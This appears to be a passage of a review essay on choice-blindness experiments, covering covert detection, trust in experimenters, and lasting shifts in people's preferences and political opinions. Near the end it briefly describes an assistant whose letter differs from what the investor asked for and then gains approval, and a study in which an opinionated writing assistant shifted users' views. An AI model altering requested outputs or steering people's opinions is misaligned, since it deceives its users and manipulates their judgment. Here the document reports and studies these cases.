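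Offering a real reward didn't help shoppers notice swaps in the supermarket. Hall and colleagues promised half the shoppers a packet of the tea or a jar of the jam they chose, expecting this to make them pay closer attention. The promise made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers expecting a gift caught fewer swaps (19.6 per cent, against 46.3 per cent without one). This is weak evidence that rewards make people less observant, since the result held for only one product and nobody had predicted it. Some shoppers may have felt awkward about complaining over a free gift. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Somerville and McGowan, which varied incentives and the strength of people's preferences, as a possible exception to the finding that relevance doesn't matter.

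Evidence that involvement in a subject helps people notice a swap is equally mixed. In the moral survey, politically active people caught more reversals during the survey when the questions were about current issues than when they were about abstract principles. Strandberg and colleagues found no reliable effect of political interest or membership of a political organisation. In the religion studies, McKay and colleagues report that religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect a reversal. This counts against the idea that religious people are unusually easy to mislead about their religious beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether caring about a subject helps, because both groups may care a great deal about whether there is an afterlife.

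### Remembering the original

Forgetting is the obvious explanation for a missed swap. To test it, Sagana and colleagues waited until participants had filled in some personality questionnaires, then told them that the computer had altered some ratings, without saying which. They asked participants to recall their original rating for each of the ten faces they had written about.

People recalled their exact original rating for 42.7 per cent of the alterations they had missed and 52.3 per cent of those they had caught, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had missed alterations because they had forgotten their ratings, the gap should have been much larger. They recalled the exact original rating on about 46 per cent of both altered and unaltered trials, and gave the computer's false rating as their own on only 2.7 per cent of altered trials.

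The study's conclusion that impaired memory can't fully explain choice blindness is reasonable, but the results still allow memory a part. The study was too small to rule out a real difference of ten percentage points, which would be large enough to matter. On a finer measure, the alterations did disturb people's recall, which was off by an average of 0.53 points for altered ratings and 0.27 for the others.

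Another problem, which Sagana and colleagues acknowledge, is that a participant who sees the same face again can rate it afresh and arrive at the same number without remembering anything. The interview experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues is less open to this objection, and it also suggests that people often have the information they need to catch a swap but don't use it at the time.

### Trust in whoever presents the outcome

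One reason participants might not use that information is that they see no need to. They normally assume that researchers know what they are doing, so when a photograph looks slightly wrong, they are more likely to doubt themselves than the researcher. Marchant and colleagues tested this in three experiments by making the researchers look competent or incompetent.

In the first experiment, 77 university students chose between 15 pairs of women's faces on a computer. The researchers had picked the pairs whose faces independent raters found least alike. After each choice, the computer showed the chosen face again, except on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth trials, when it showed the rejected face instead. The student then clicked one of seven buttons to explain the choice. Six named features such as eyes or mouth, and the seventh read "I chose the other card".

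Between the eighth and ninth trials, participants in two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error and went to get help. A professional actor posing as a researcher came to help them. He was self-assured with one group and said he could deal with the problem, but he told the other group that he didn't really have the skills to fix it. After three minutes, he typed a command and the experiment resumed. The third group, a control, continued without interruption.

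| Objected to the swap on | Competent | Control | Incompetent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 7 (before the error) | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Trial 10 | 11% | 13% | 44% |
| Trial 14 | 15% | 29% | 30% |

The incompetent researcher made students about four times as likely to object to the next swap, without making them any less confident in their choices. The competent researcher made no difference compared with the control group. Marchant and colleagues infer that people assume by default that experimenters don't make mistakes, so a show of competence only confirms what they already believed. Both actor groups had the same interruption, so it can't explain the difference between them.

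By the fourteenth trial, the three groups no longer differed reliably. The control group had caught up, perhaps because some of its members had learned from experience that the computer made mistakes. The rate in the incompetent group had fallen, and the researchers guess that those students were losing interest.

In the second experiment, the actor posed as another participant and chatted with each of 41 students in the waiting room about the laboratory's reputation, work and staff. Five of the 20 who heard bad things objected to the first swap, while none of the 21 who heard good things did. Over the later swaps, the gap narrowed from 25 percentage points to about 10 and finally to less than one. The third experiment ran online with 442 people and varied only the welcome message, which presented the researchers as either experienced or inexperienced. The researchers also reworded the last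 button as "I actually prefer the other face", so that it hinted less at a swap. People told that the researchers were inexperienced again objected more often to the first swap, but not to the later ones.

These results could mean that distrustful people look more carefully. They could also mean that people see the same things but need less evidence before they object. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such judgements, separates the two by taking account of false alarms, which here are objections to a face that really was the chosen one. It measures how well people tell swaps from ordinary trials as

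d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the proportion of swaps they object to, F is the proportion of ordinary trials they object to, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If people merely become readier to object, H and F both rise and d′ stays roughly the same. If they become better at spotting swaps, d′ rises.

In the second experiment, people objected to 8 per cent of swaps and 0.4 per cent of ordinary trials in the competent condition, and to 20 and 2.9 per cent in the incompetent one. The d′ values were about 1.2 and 1.1 respectively, which suggests that the gossip only made people more willing to object. In the first experiment, however, d′ after the error screen was about 1.1 with the competent researcher and 1.7 with the incompetent one, as though those students were checking more carefully. But each of these values depends on between one and seven false alarms,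 so they are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

Marchant and colleagues similarly propose that a swap produces a faint sense that something is wrong, which people report only if it passes a threshold. Signs of incompetence might lower the threshold by making a mistake seem more likely or by making it easier to point one out. The researchers favour the first explanation but can't rule out the second. Someone who has just watched an experimenter struggle with a computer may well feel less rude about mentioning another problem.

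Marchant and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Sagana and others warned participants in an eyewitness identification task that errors might occur. The warning didn't make people detect more swaps, though it may have made them respond faster when they did detect one. A general warning is easy to read and forget, whereas a researcher who can't fix his own computer gives people evidence that something could go wrong in this particular session. This difference could matter for people reviewing an AI system's work under a standing notice that it can make mistakes, although neither experiment tested that.

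### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| What changed | People | Objected at the time | Any measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam (Hall and colleagues) | 180 shoppers for jam and tea together | 14% | 33% |
| Tea (same study) | as above | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles (Hall and colleagues) | 81 | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues (same study) | 79 | 49% | 50% |
| Ratings of faces (Sagana and colleagues) | 88 | 41% | – |
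| Political answers (Strandberg and colleagues) | 118 | 58% | – |
| School chairs (Sauerland and colleagues) | 87 | 10% | 56% |
| Pensions (McLaughlin and Somerville) | 100 | – | at most 37% |

The procedures in this table differ in how easy it is to object, so the table alone doesn't show that people know their political views better than their taste in jam. A shopper has to tell a friendly stranger that something is wrong with the jar, while someone with a tablet can tap "change" and draw a new mark. Strandberg's experimenters even told people who seemed unhappy with an answer that they could alter it.

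The researchers also differed in what they counted as noticing a swap. When Strandberg and colleagues asked why people had corrected their political answers, 29 per cent of the corrections came from people who said they had changed their minds. These people apparently took the altered answer for their own and then disagreed with it. Without them, the rate would fall from 58 per cent to about 41, the same as for the ratings of faces. The 33 per cent for jam would fall to about 21 without the shoppers who only remarked on a change in taste.

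The number of swaps matters too. The pupils had one chance to notice a swap, while Sagana's participants had three, and their detection rate rose from 35 per cent on the first to 47 per cent on the last. The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare, because there is no common scale for a reversed moral principle, three points on a rating and the difference between lime and ginger jam. In the experiment with the fake Windows error, everyone saw the same faces and buttons, but on one trial students objected to either 11 or 44 per cent of the swaps, depending on how the man who came to help had behaved. Most of the differences between materials in the table are smaller than this 33-point gap.

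## Failing to notice or staying silent

A person objects to a swap only if they notice it and decide to mention it. Detection rates in choice-blindness experiments mostly count people who did both, so a low rate could mean that few people noticed or that few people spoke up. Researchers use the term *covert detection* for noticing a swap as it happens but not mentioning it.

Soon after the original photograph experiment, Moore and Haggard (2006) suggested in *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know'* that participants might suspect a mismatch but be unwilling to admit it to the experimenter. In their view, someone holding the wrong photograph can either accept that their choice didn't have the effect they wanted or find new reasons that make it look successful, and the second is easier when the choice hardly matters.

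Moore and Haggard proposed testing this with more important choices, such as moral ones, or by giving people independent evidence that they would sometimes not get what they chose. Other researchers have since run similar tests of both kinds. Many people still accepted reversals of their moral opinions, while students who had watched a researcher struggle with a computer objected more often to the next swap, but neither result shows what the silent participants had noticed.

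### Swaps that people picked out afterwards

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025), by Pablo Grassi, Lena Hoeppe, Emre Baytimur and Andreas Bartels of the University of Tübingen in Germany, reports two experiments on this question. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had received the higher rating in a photography competition. After 16 of the choices, they rated the chosen picture's beauty and their confidence, then looked at a cross for two and a half seconds. They then saw a photograph for five seconds and explained aloud why they had chosen it. On eight of these 16 trials, the computer showed the photograph they had rejected. An experimenter was in the room, but nobody had asked participants to check the pictures or report mistakes.

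At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything special. They then revealed the swaps and handed out a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a different order. Participants marked the pairs they thought the computer had swapped.

Participants objected to 56.4 per cent of the swaps when they happened, but later picked out 84.5 per cent on the sheet. They rarely marked a pair wrongly. Only ten of the 41 people objected to the first swap, yet 31 later picked it out. Ten others never objected to any swap, but they found an average of 6.7 of the eight, about as many as everyone else.

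In the second experiment, 23 people looked at pairs of grey photographs of women's faces, like those in the Lund studies, and said which face in each pair they found more attractive.

| | Colour photographs | Grey faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps people objected to at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Swaps they picked out afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Swaps they neither objected to nor picked out | 7.0% | 26.1% |
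| Of the swaps they objected to, share picked out afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Of the swaps they let pass, share picked out afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Pairs wrongly marked, per person | 0.7 | 1.9 |

(The paper gives the 83.3 per cent once as 115 swaps out of 135 and once as 115 out of 138. Only 138 produces that percentage, and it also fits the paper's other totals.)

Grassi and colleagues treat swaps that people let pass but later picked out as covert detections. The two experiments had almost the same results when only objections are counted, but they differed widely in covert detections. Across both experiments, 135 of 206 unreported swaps (65.5 per cent) were covertly detected, and 115 of those 135 came from the colour photographs.

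The sheet was a poor test of which face swaps people had noticed. They later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass, but they also failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they had complained about, which they had certainly noticed. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that silently noticed swaps are as easy to remember as those people complained about, and that people mark unnoticed swaps only as often as they wrongly mark other pairs. On those assumptions, participants had noticed about half of the face swaps and nearly all of the photograph swaps that they let pass.

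Both estimates could be too high or too low. Complaining about a picture probably makes the swap easier to remember, so people may have silently noticed more swaps than the correction suggests. But they may also have worked out some of the swaps only after hearing about them. Someone who sees a pair on the sheet might remember choosing the beach and explaining what was nice about the forest, and only then connect the two. The small number of wrong marks doesn't rule this out, because people who reason this way will usually be right.

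Participants' comments before the researchers revealed the swaps are harder to attribute to hindsight. When asked whether they had noticed anything special about the photograph experiment, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed selections. Four did not mention them, and the other seven had no recorded answer. One person who had never objected said, "From time to time I was shown the wrong picture". In the original Lund experiment, almost no one had mentioned the swaps in response to a similar question. With the grey faces, 11 of the 20 people who answered mentioned them.

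By the end of the photograph experiment, most people had noticed that something was wrong. That result doesn't show when they noticed or how many individual swaps they caught. People had many more chances to become suspicious with eight swaps than with the three in the original experiment, and the odds of an objection nearly doubled with each further swap. Someone who realises at the third swap that the pictures are unreliable may also decide in hindsight that the first one was wrong.

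The first swap is therefore the best guide to what unsuspecting people notice, but it gives only a rough estimate. About a quarter of participants objected to it, and about three quarters picked it out afterwards. The share who noticed it at the time is probably between the two.

Grassi and colleagues also write that up to 80 per cent of participants in the photograph experiment showed covert detection. This figure counts all 33 people who let at least one swap pass, including anyone who objected to most of the swaps and simply missed one. It is an upper limit on how many people ever noticed a swap without saying so, not the share of swaps that people silently noticed.

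Researchers who study *inattentional blindness*, the failure to see an unexpected object while concentrating on something else, face a similar problem. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 107 of 374 people said they had not noticed anything unusual. When asked whether the unexpected object had been on the left or the right, 68 of them answered correctly and 39 did not. If the 39 were guessing, about 39 of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses too, which leaves 29 people, or about 8 per cent of the whole sample, who had picked up something. Counting every "no" as blindness therefore overstated it in that experiment, but only modestly. A correct answer could also come from a faint impression that the person would not describe as noticing.

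### Reasons for keeping quiet

In the Tübingen questionnaire, people who had let swaps pass could pick one or more reasons for saying nothing from a list. Of 13 people who had objected to some swaps but not others, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected an error in the computer or the experiment. Of the ten who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

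People who think they pressed the wrong key have noticed the mismatch but blame themselves, so they see nothing to report. Some were waiting until they felt sure. At the sixth swap, one participant told the experimenter, "I'm pretty sure I selected the other image", and added that they had suspected the same thing on earlier occasions but wondered if the mistake was theirs. Embarrassment is not the main reason for staying silent in these answers.

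Other participants seem to have been content with the picture they got. One explained a swapped photograph by saying the two looked similar, "but then this one - it looks more vivid". This person later identified the pair as swapped, so they may have known that the picture was not their original choice and changed their mind.

Confidence also seems to have affected whether people spoke up. In both experiments, participants objected more often when they had been confident in their choice, but confidence had little or no effect on which swaps they picked out later. Grassi and colleagues infer that people also noticed swaps of uncertain choices but stayed silent about more of them. This inference is reasonable for the photographs but less convincing for the faces, where people forgot so many of the swaps they had noticed that an effect of confidence could easily have failed to show up on the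 sheet.

If people play along knowingly, their explanations also need a different interpretation. Eight of the ten participants who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. Grassi and colleagues call this confabulation, but confabulation in the usual sense is sincere. A participant who knows the picture is wrong may assume this is part of the task and make up a reason for choosing it, much as a student defends an assigned position in a debate. Some of the people who praised the wrong face in the Lund experiments may have been doing the same. Their explanations resembled ordinary ones, but that doesn't rule this out.

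However, these answers about silence deserve some of the suspicion that Nisbett and Wilson directed at people's explanations in general. Participants chose them from a list after learning about the swaps, and someone who had missed several might have been more comfortable choosing "I thought I pressed the wrong key" than admitting they hadn't noticed. The remarks people made during the experiment are better evidence, but they come from people who eventually spoke up.

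### What wider pupils show

The researchers also wanted evidence that didn't depend on what people said. Pupils widen when something arouses or surprises a person, even if the light stays the same. In *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome*, de Gee, Correa and colleagues (2021) found this response when a decision's outcome differed from what people expected. Grassi and colleagues therefore matched the brightness of their pictures and measured pupil size during the five seconds before participants explained their choice. They expected wider pupils whenever someone noticed a swap, whether or not the person mentioned it.

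The table shows how much wider pupils were on swap trials than on ordinary trials, in standardised units, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Swaps that people | Colour photographs | Grey faces |
|---|---|---|
| objected to at the time | 0.65 (0.48 to 0.81) | 0.52 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| only picked out afterwards | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.72) | 0.85 (0.27 to 1.43) |
| neither objected to nor picked out | 0.25 (−0.11 to 0.61) | 0.53 (0.13 to 0.92) |

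The photograph results fit covert detection well. Pupils widened about as much for swaps that people only picked out later as for swaps they objected to, and seemed to widen less for swaps they never identified. But participants identified almost every swap, so the estimate for unidentified ones rests on 16 trials from 11 people. It is compatible both with no response and with a response nearly as large as when people objected.

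With the faces, people's pupils also widened for swaps that they neither objected to nor picked out. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten which pairs they were, which is plausible because they also forgot many of their own complaints. Or pupils may widen without the person realising that the picture is wrong, in which case wider pupils are not good evidence that anyone noticed the photograph swaps either.

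In an earlier study from Lund, *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, Pärnamets (2015) interpreted the same kind of measurement differently. In the experiment, 76 people each made 36 choices between faces, eight of which were swapped. They explained their choices by selecting one of six facial features, or a seventh option for preferring the other face. They caught 59 per cent of the swaps. When they caught a swap, they responded faster, looked less at the face and more at the options, and had wider pupils than when they accepted one. Accepted swaps resembled ordinary trials in many respects. Pärnamets took this as evidence that the people who accepted them were not hiding that they had noticed.

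A 2023 version of the study, which Grassi and colleagues discuss, complicates this interpretation. Pupils were widest when people caught a swap, but they were also wider for accepted swaps than for ordinary trials. Pärnamets and colleagues suggested that the extra widening for accepted swaps reflected mental effort and that people were unaware of the swap. Grassi and colleagues reply that people also took longer over accepted swaps than over ordinary trials, which may mean they knew something was wrong. They add that Pärnamets and colleagues never asked participants to identify the swaps afterwards. The accepted swaps could therefore include both noticed and missed ones.

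Such a mixture would explain why pupils widened by an intermediate amount, but so would a moderate effort to make sense of an unexpected face. People may also have looked less at the rejected picture while choosing, and its unfamiliarity could affect their pupils even if they didn't sense a mistake. De Gee and colleagues report in the preprint of their study that the surprise response depended on people being aware of the feedback about their decision. This supports the Tübingen reading only weakly, because everyone in a choice-blindness experiment is aware of the picture, and the question is whether they are aware that it's the wrong one.

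Pupil size is also a weak guide to individual trials. Using a simple cut-off, Grassi and colleagues could tell swap trials from ordinary ones 65.5 per cent of the time with photographs and 60.8 per cent with faces. They could not tell the swaps that people objected to from the ones they let pass any better than chance. People may have noticed both kinds equally, pupils may respond to the rejected picture whether or not people notice the swap, or the measurement may be too noisy to show a difference. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their comparisons had too few trials to detect one.

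### Evidence that people do miss swaps

The Lund group has several arguments against covert detection. Vogel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's scores for social desirability, the tendency to present oneself favourably, were unrelated to whether they accepted swaps. One of these studies also found no relation with compliance. Grassi and colleagues describe the results of this research as mixed. Even if the scores are unrelated, people might keep quiet for reasons other than making a good impression, such as thinking they pressed the wrong key or that the swap is part of the task.

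*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (Remington, White and colleagues, 2024) has a similar limit. The researchers reasoned that autistic people are less susceptible to social pressure, so they compared 16 autistic adults with 21 non-autistic adults. Both groups accepted swapped faces at equivalent rates on a computer task, and the researchers concluded that social pressure doesn't influence choice blindness. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and a computer task probably involves less social pressure to begin with.

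Vogel and colleagues also cite the finding that most people who accept swaps say they would notice one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who had noticed and kept quiet would truthfully give the same answer. It is some evidence that these people didn't mention the swaps even when the Lund researchers gave them an obvious opportunity. Accepting a swap can also change people's later preferences, which would be strange if they were only being polite. But someone who notices the swap and decides the other picture is fine may also prefer it later.

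Making it easier to object doesn't eliminate the effect. In the cursor experiment by Vogel and colleagues, participants could reject a face without accusing anyone of a mistake, and they still accepted most ordinary swaps. But the button for rejecting a face only let them say that they preferred the other one, so someone who noticed the swap and no longer minded would have had no reason to press it.

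A more direct approach is to tell participants in advance that there will be swaps and ask them to spot them. They then have no reason to think a wrong picture is their own mistake or to play along. In an online experiment, participants given these instructions still accepted some unchosen outcomes as their own (Vogel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022, *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks*). Olson, Artenie and colleagues, a team from outside Lund, likewise report in *Exploring the mechanism of choice blindness* that choice blindness doesn't require deception, although they consider it unclear how well its effects generalise.

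People who are trying to catch swaps and still miss them are not staying silent out of politeness, so their misses are the best evidence that some failures to notice are real. But we can't tell from them how many of the silent people in an ordinary experiment noticed the swap, since a task can produce both real failures and detections that people don't report.

Other people may fit neither description. They sense that the picture is wrong, conclude that they must have misremembered, and then sincerely explain why they chose it. Grassi and colleagues think this is likely in experiments with card tricks, where the only other explanation seems to be that a photograph changed in someone's hand. Vogel and colleagues (2022) propose a very similar model, in which people accept the wrong outcome when their belief that the feedback is reliable outweighs the signs of a mismatch.

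It can be reasonable for participants to blame their memory when a face looks unfamiliar. Suppose a participant thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the experimenter will hand over the wrong photograph. The face then looks unfamiliar, which is 50 times more likely if the photograph is the wrong one than if it is the right one. The chance of a swap rises only to about 5 per cent, so the participant should still conclude that their memory is at fault. After catching one swap, they will expect others, and a much fainter doubt will be enough to make them object. This would help explain why objections became more frequent as the Tübingen experiments went on.

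These studies suggest that not everyone who stays silent has failed to notice the swap. Covert detection was probably common in the Tübingen photograph experiment, where the pictures were easy to remember and there were many swaps. Its frequency is less clear among people choosing between faces, and even less clear in the original card experiment, which had fewer swaps and a convincing trick. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to such experiments, but they see no reason why covert detection should occur only in experiments run on computers.

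### What the dispute changes

Whether people fail to notice the swap or notice and stay silent matters for claims about self-knowledge. If they don't notice that they are holding the wrong photo, their knowledge of what they chose a few seconds earlier is surprisingly fragile, or at least they don't use it. That knowledge is intact if they notice and keep quiet, and their silence then reflects their assumptions and manners.

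Covert detection would not show that people know why they made their choices, though. Moore and Haggard think we usually know what we are doing, but that our reasons are much easier to reinterpret afterwards. So even if every silent participant had noticed the swap, Nisbett and Wilson could still be right about how people explain their choices.

The dispute matters less to someone who sees only the approval. Suppose the investor in Yang's experiment notices that the letter suspends the investment instead of cancelling it, assumes they worded the request badly, and sends the letter anyway. The company that runs the assistant would see the same approval as if the investor had missed the change. In both cases, the letter differs from what the investor originally asked for.

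The difference is useful when someone can ask a follow-up question, because people who silently noticed a change can often say so then. Most participants in the Tübingen photograph experiment did when the researchers asked whether anything had seemed special. People who missed the change would need to see or recall what they originally wanted before they could report it.

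## Whether people come to prefer what they accepted

A follow-up question can reveal what someone originally wanted only if accepting the wrong thing didn't change that preference. According to *self-perception theory*, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, it may have, because people often infer what they like from what they seem to have chosen. The theory is close to Dennett's view of intentions, but it concerns preferences. If people also explain the choice, they have a reason to like the face they accepted as well as a belief that they chose it.

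*Cognitive dissonance* theory predicts much the same result for a different reason. According to this theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their preferences, so they change their preferences to relieve the discomfort. Johansson and colleagues think self-perception fits their results better, mainly because the first Lund pupil study found no sign of surprise at accepted swaps. The 2023 version weakens that argument. Vogel and colleagues add that people may remember things better when they think they chose them, or may want to be consistent.

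Believing that one has chosen something seems to matter more than actually choosing it. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan asked people to choose between holiday destinations whose names supposedly flashed by too quickly to read. The flashes were nonsense symbols, so participants had nothing to base a choice on. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they had supposedly chosen, but not when they thought a computer had chosen.

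### Choosing between the same faces again

Psychologists have claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. But Chen and Risen found the same pattern in 2010 when people chose only after giving both ratings, so the choice couldn't have caused it. The pattern appears because ratings are imprecise, and a choice helps show which painting the person liked slightly more all along. To test whether choices change preferences, experimenters therefore need to control what people believe they chose, which they can do with a swap.

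Johansson and colleagues used the card trick on 40 people, mostly students, who each chose between 15 pairs of women's faces. Participants explained their choice and rated both faces for six of the pairs, and in three of those six the researchers had handed them the face they rejected. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, without any swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

Participants chose their original face again 93 per cent of the time on ordinary trials, but only 57 per cent of the time after a swap. In the final ratings, the face they originally chose scored 1.2 points out of 10 higher than the other face on ordinary trials and 0.2 points higher after a swap. The gap was smaller after a swap mostly because participants gave higher ratings to the face they had first rejected.

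Participants returned to their original choice after 83 per cent of the swaps they had detected, but after only 44 per cent of those they had missed. Accepting the swap may not have caused the whole difference, because people with a weak preference are probably more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently the next time. Comparing all swapped pairs with all ordinary ones avoids this problem, because the experimenters swapped pairs at random.

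People might also have come to like the substituted face just because they spent longer looking at it. The researchers tested this with another 40 people, none of whom rated any faces. Half went through the usual procedure with swaps. The other half held one face from each of the six pairs for ten seconds, and when it was the one they had rejected, the experimenter said so while handing it over.

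| Share who chose the same face again | Held the chosen face | Held the rejected face |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with swaps and ratings | 93% | 57% |
| Second experiment, with swaps | 83% | 62% |
| Second experiment, not misled | 88% | 78% |

The data suggest that familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, which is a weaker conclusion than Johansson and colleagues' claim that it can't be the mechanism. The difference between 62 and 78 per cent was barely statistically significant, and the drop from 88 to 78 per cent could be due to chance or a small effect of familiarity. The misled group also explained their choices and the other group did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of believing they had chosen a face from the effect of arguing for it.

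### A smaller effect that faded

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, raised another problem with the first experiment. Participants had always rated the face in their hand before the other. If they tended to score the first face higher, this could have looked like a change in preference and influenced what they did later. The second experiment partly answers this objection, because the swap still made people less consistent when nobody rated anything. But consistency fell by 22 percentage points instead of 37, so the ratings may have enlarged the original effect.

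Taya and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore choose one face from each of 20 pairs on a computer. For ten pairs, participants only made a choice. For five others, they then saw the chosen face again and typed an explanation, and for the last five, they did the same with the rejected face. About six minutes later, on average, they rated all 40 faces one at a time, in random order. About two weeks later, 25 of them rated the faces again online. The table shows how much higher these 25 rated the faces they had chosen than the ones they had rejected, in standardised units.

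| | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose only | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the chosen face | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the rejected face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, the swap weakened people's preferences but did not reverse them on average. Participants rated the rejected face above the chosen one in 24 per cent of swapped pairs and 15 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After two weeks, the three kinds of pair no longer differed, though a study of 25 people could have missed a small remaining effect.

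Explaining why they chose a face also increased people's preference for it when they really had chosen it, so the process that makes people like a substitute may also strengthen ordinary choices. Johansson and colleagues answer the objection that their participants never had a preference to begin with by pointing out that people chose the same face again on 93 per cent of ordinary trials. But those people had already held the chosen face, praised it and rated it, which may have made their preference firmer than it was at first.

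### From survey answers to votes

People's voting intentions a week before an election ought to be much firmer than their preferences between strangers' faces. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested this late in Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. They asked 160 people to mark their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line running from one coalition to the other, then answer 12 questions on which the coalitions disagreed, such as petrol tax.

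For 113 of these people, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the opposing coalition and stuck it over the first. Participants explained some of the answers, then added them all up with the experimenter to see which coalition they favoured. They corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92 per cent of participants accepted a total that favoured the opposing coalition. When they marked their voting intention again, their marks had moved by an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the altered total. The average movement was 1.7 millimetres in the control group of 47, whose answers nobody altered.

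Hall and colleagues report that up to 48 per cent of participants were willing to consider switching coalitions, but that figure includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after, and 6 per cent who started undecided then picked a side. Of all participants, 10 per cent switched from one coalition to the other and 19 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. These are still large changes for a conversation about a survey, but the researchers measured intentions within minutes and revealed the trick straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether any votes would have changed.

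The same procedure had no such effect in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated it in Buenos Aires shortly before the second round of the 2015 presidential election, with trained magicians as interviewers. Their 56 participants caught 40 per cent of the altered answers they discussed. None of those who had named a candidate changed their voting intention, though about five would have been expected to if they had switched sides as often as people did in Sweden.

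An online version with 3,106 people had a similar result. The program reversed two answers for each person in the treatment group, and 5 per cent of that group later changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance. The manipulation was also much weaker than in Sweden, where the researchers altered almost seven answers on average. The Argentine researchers counted only changes of candidate, so they would have missed people who became less sure, and such people made up a large part of the Swedish result.

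Many of the Buenos Aires participants said they felt too strongly about the other party to vote for it, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. About half of the Swedes who were unmoved by their altered score mentioned their ideology or how they had voted before. This fits self-perception theory quite well, since a survey score is one piece of evidence about whom a person supports and should count for little with someone who has plenty of other evidence.

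### How long altered opinions last

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues followed people for longer in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In two experiments at Lund University, with 140 and 232 participants, they used much the same tablet survey as in the 2019 experiment. They altered two of the four answers that participants reviewed. Half of the participants only had to read each statement aloud and say where they stood, while the other half also had to explain why. Everyone answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

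Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. In the two experiments combined, their later answers to those questions had moved a long way towards the altered position.

| Average shift on accepted answers, out of 100 | Minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only stated the answer | 20 | 10 |
| Also explained it | 30 | 20 |

A week later, 41 per cent of the altered answers that people had accepted in the first experiment, and 47 per cent in the second, were still on the opposite side of the scale's midpoint from the person's original answer. Among answers the tablet had not altered, 12 and 17 per cent had crossed the midpoint.

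These numbers cover only the people who accepted an alteration. They had been less confident in those answers from the start, with average confidence of 56 and 58 out of 100 in the two experiments, compared with 70 and 77 for answers that people corrected. Perhaps, then, the alterations changed only opinions that were already uncertain. Someone who was never sure about renationalising schools might see their answer marked as in favour, think of a reason for it, and find that reason convincing.

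Uncertainty alone can't explain the shift, because the tablet picked the altered questions at random. Across all altered answers, including those people corrected, opinions moved about 12 or 13 points further than on unaltered questions after a few minutes, and about 5 to 7 points further after a week. So the alteration caused a change that partly lasted a week. Uncertainty probably helps explain who accepted an altered answer, but in the first experiment, where the researchers checked, it didn't predict how far their opinions moved afterwards.

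It is less certain that arguing for an answer strengthens the change. People who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations (about 55 per cent, against 45), perhaps because explaining made them think. This may have removed the people who were hardest to convince from the comparison. If none of those removed would have changed their answers, the average among the rest would rise from 20 points to about 24, so this could account for some of the ten-point difference but probably not all of it. When the researchers compared the two groups on all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining made no reliable difference in either experiment.

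Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who talked for longer did not move further towards it, although one might expect them to if arguments cause the shift. Among people who eventually corrected the answer, those who took longer moved somewhat more towards the altered version. The researchers had the impression that these people often began defending the altered answer before they backtracked. They may also have taken longer because they were less sure.

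Rieznik and colleagues offer a different reason to doubt that people fully adopt the altered answers. In their online experiment, people rated their confidence in altered answers they had let stand at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at a similar point on the scale. The researchers call this "unconscious detection of self-deception". But the Lund experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that people tend to miss alterations to answers they were already less sure about. Rieznik and colleagues only asked about confidence after altering the answers, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

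Strandberg and colleagues think the participants drew a sensible conclusion from false information about themselves. On their account, a person asked for their opinion again has a faint memory of their original answer and a clearer memory of the altered one. Giving the two equal weight would put the new answer about halfway between them, which is roughly where people's answers ended up after a few minutes.

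### Writing with a biased assistant

The closest evidence involving AI comes from writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant configured to favor one side. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

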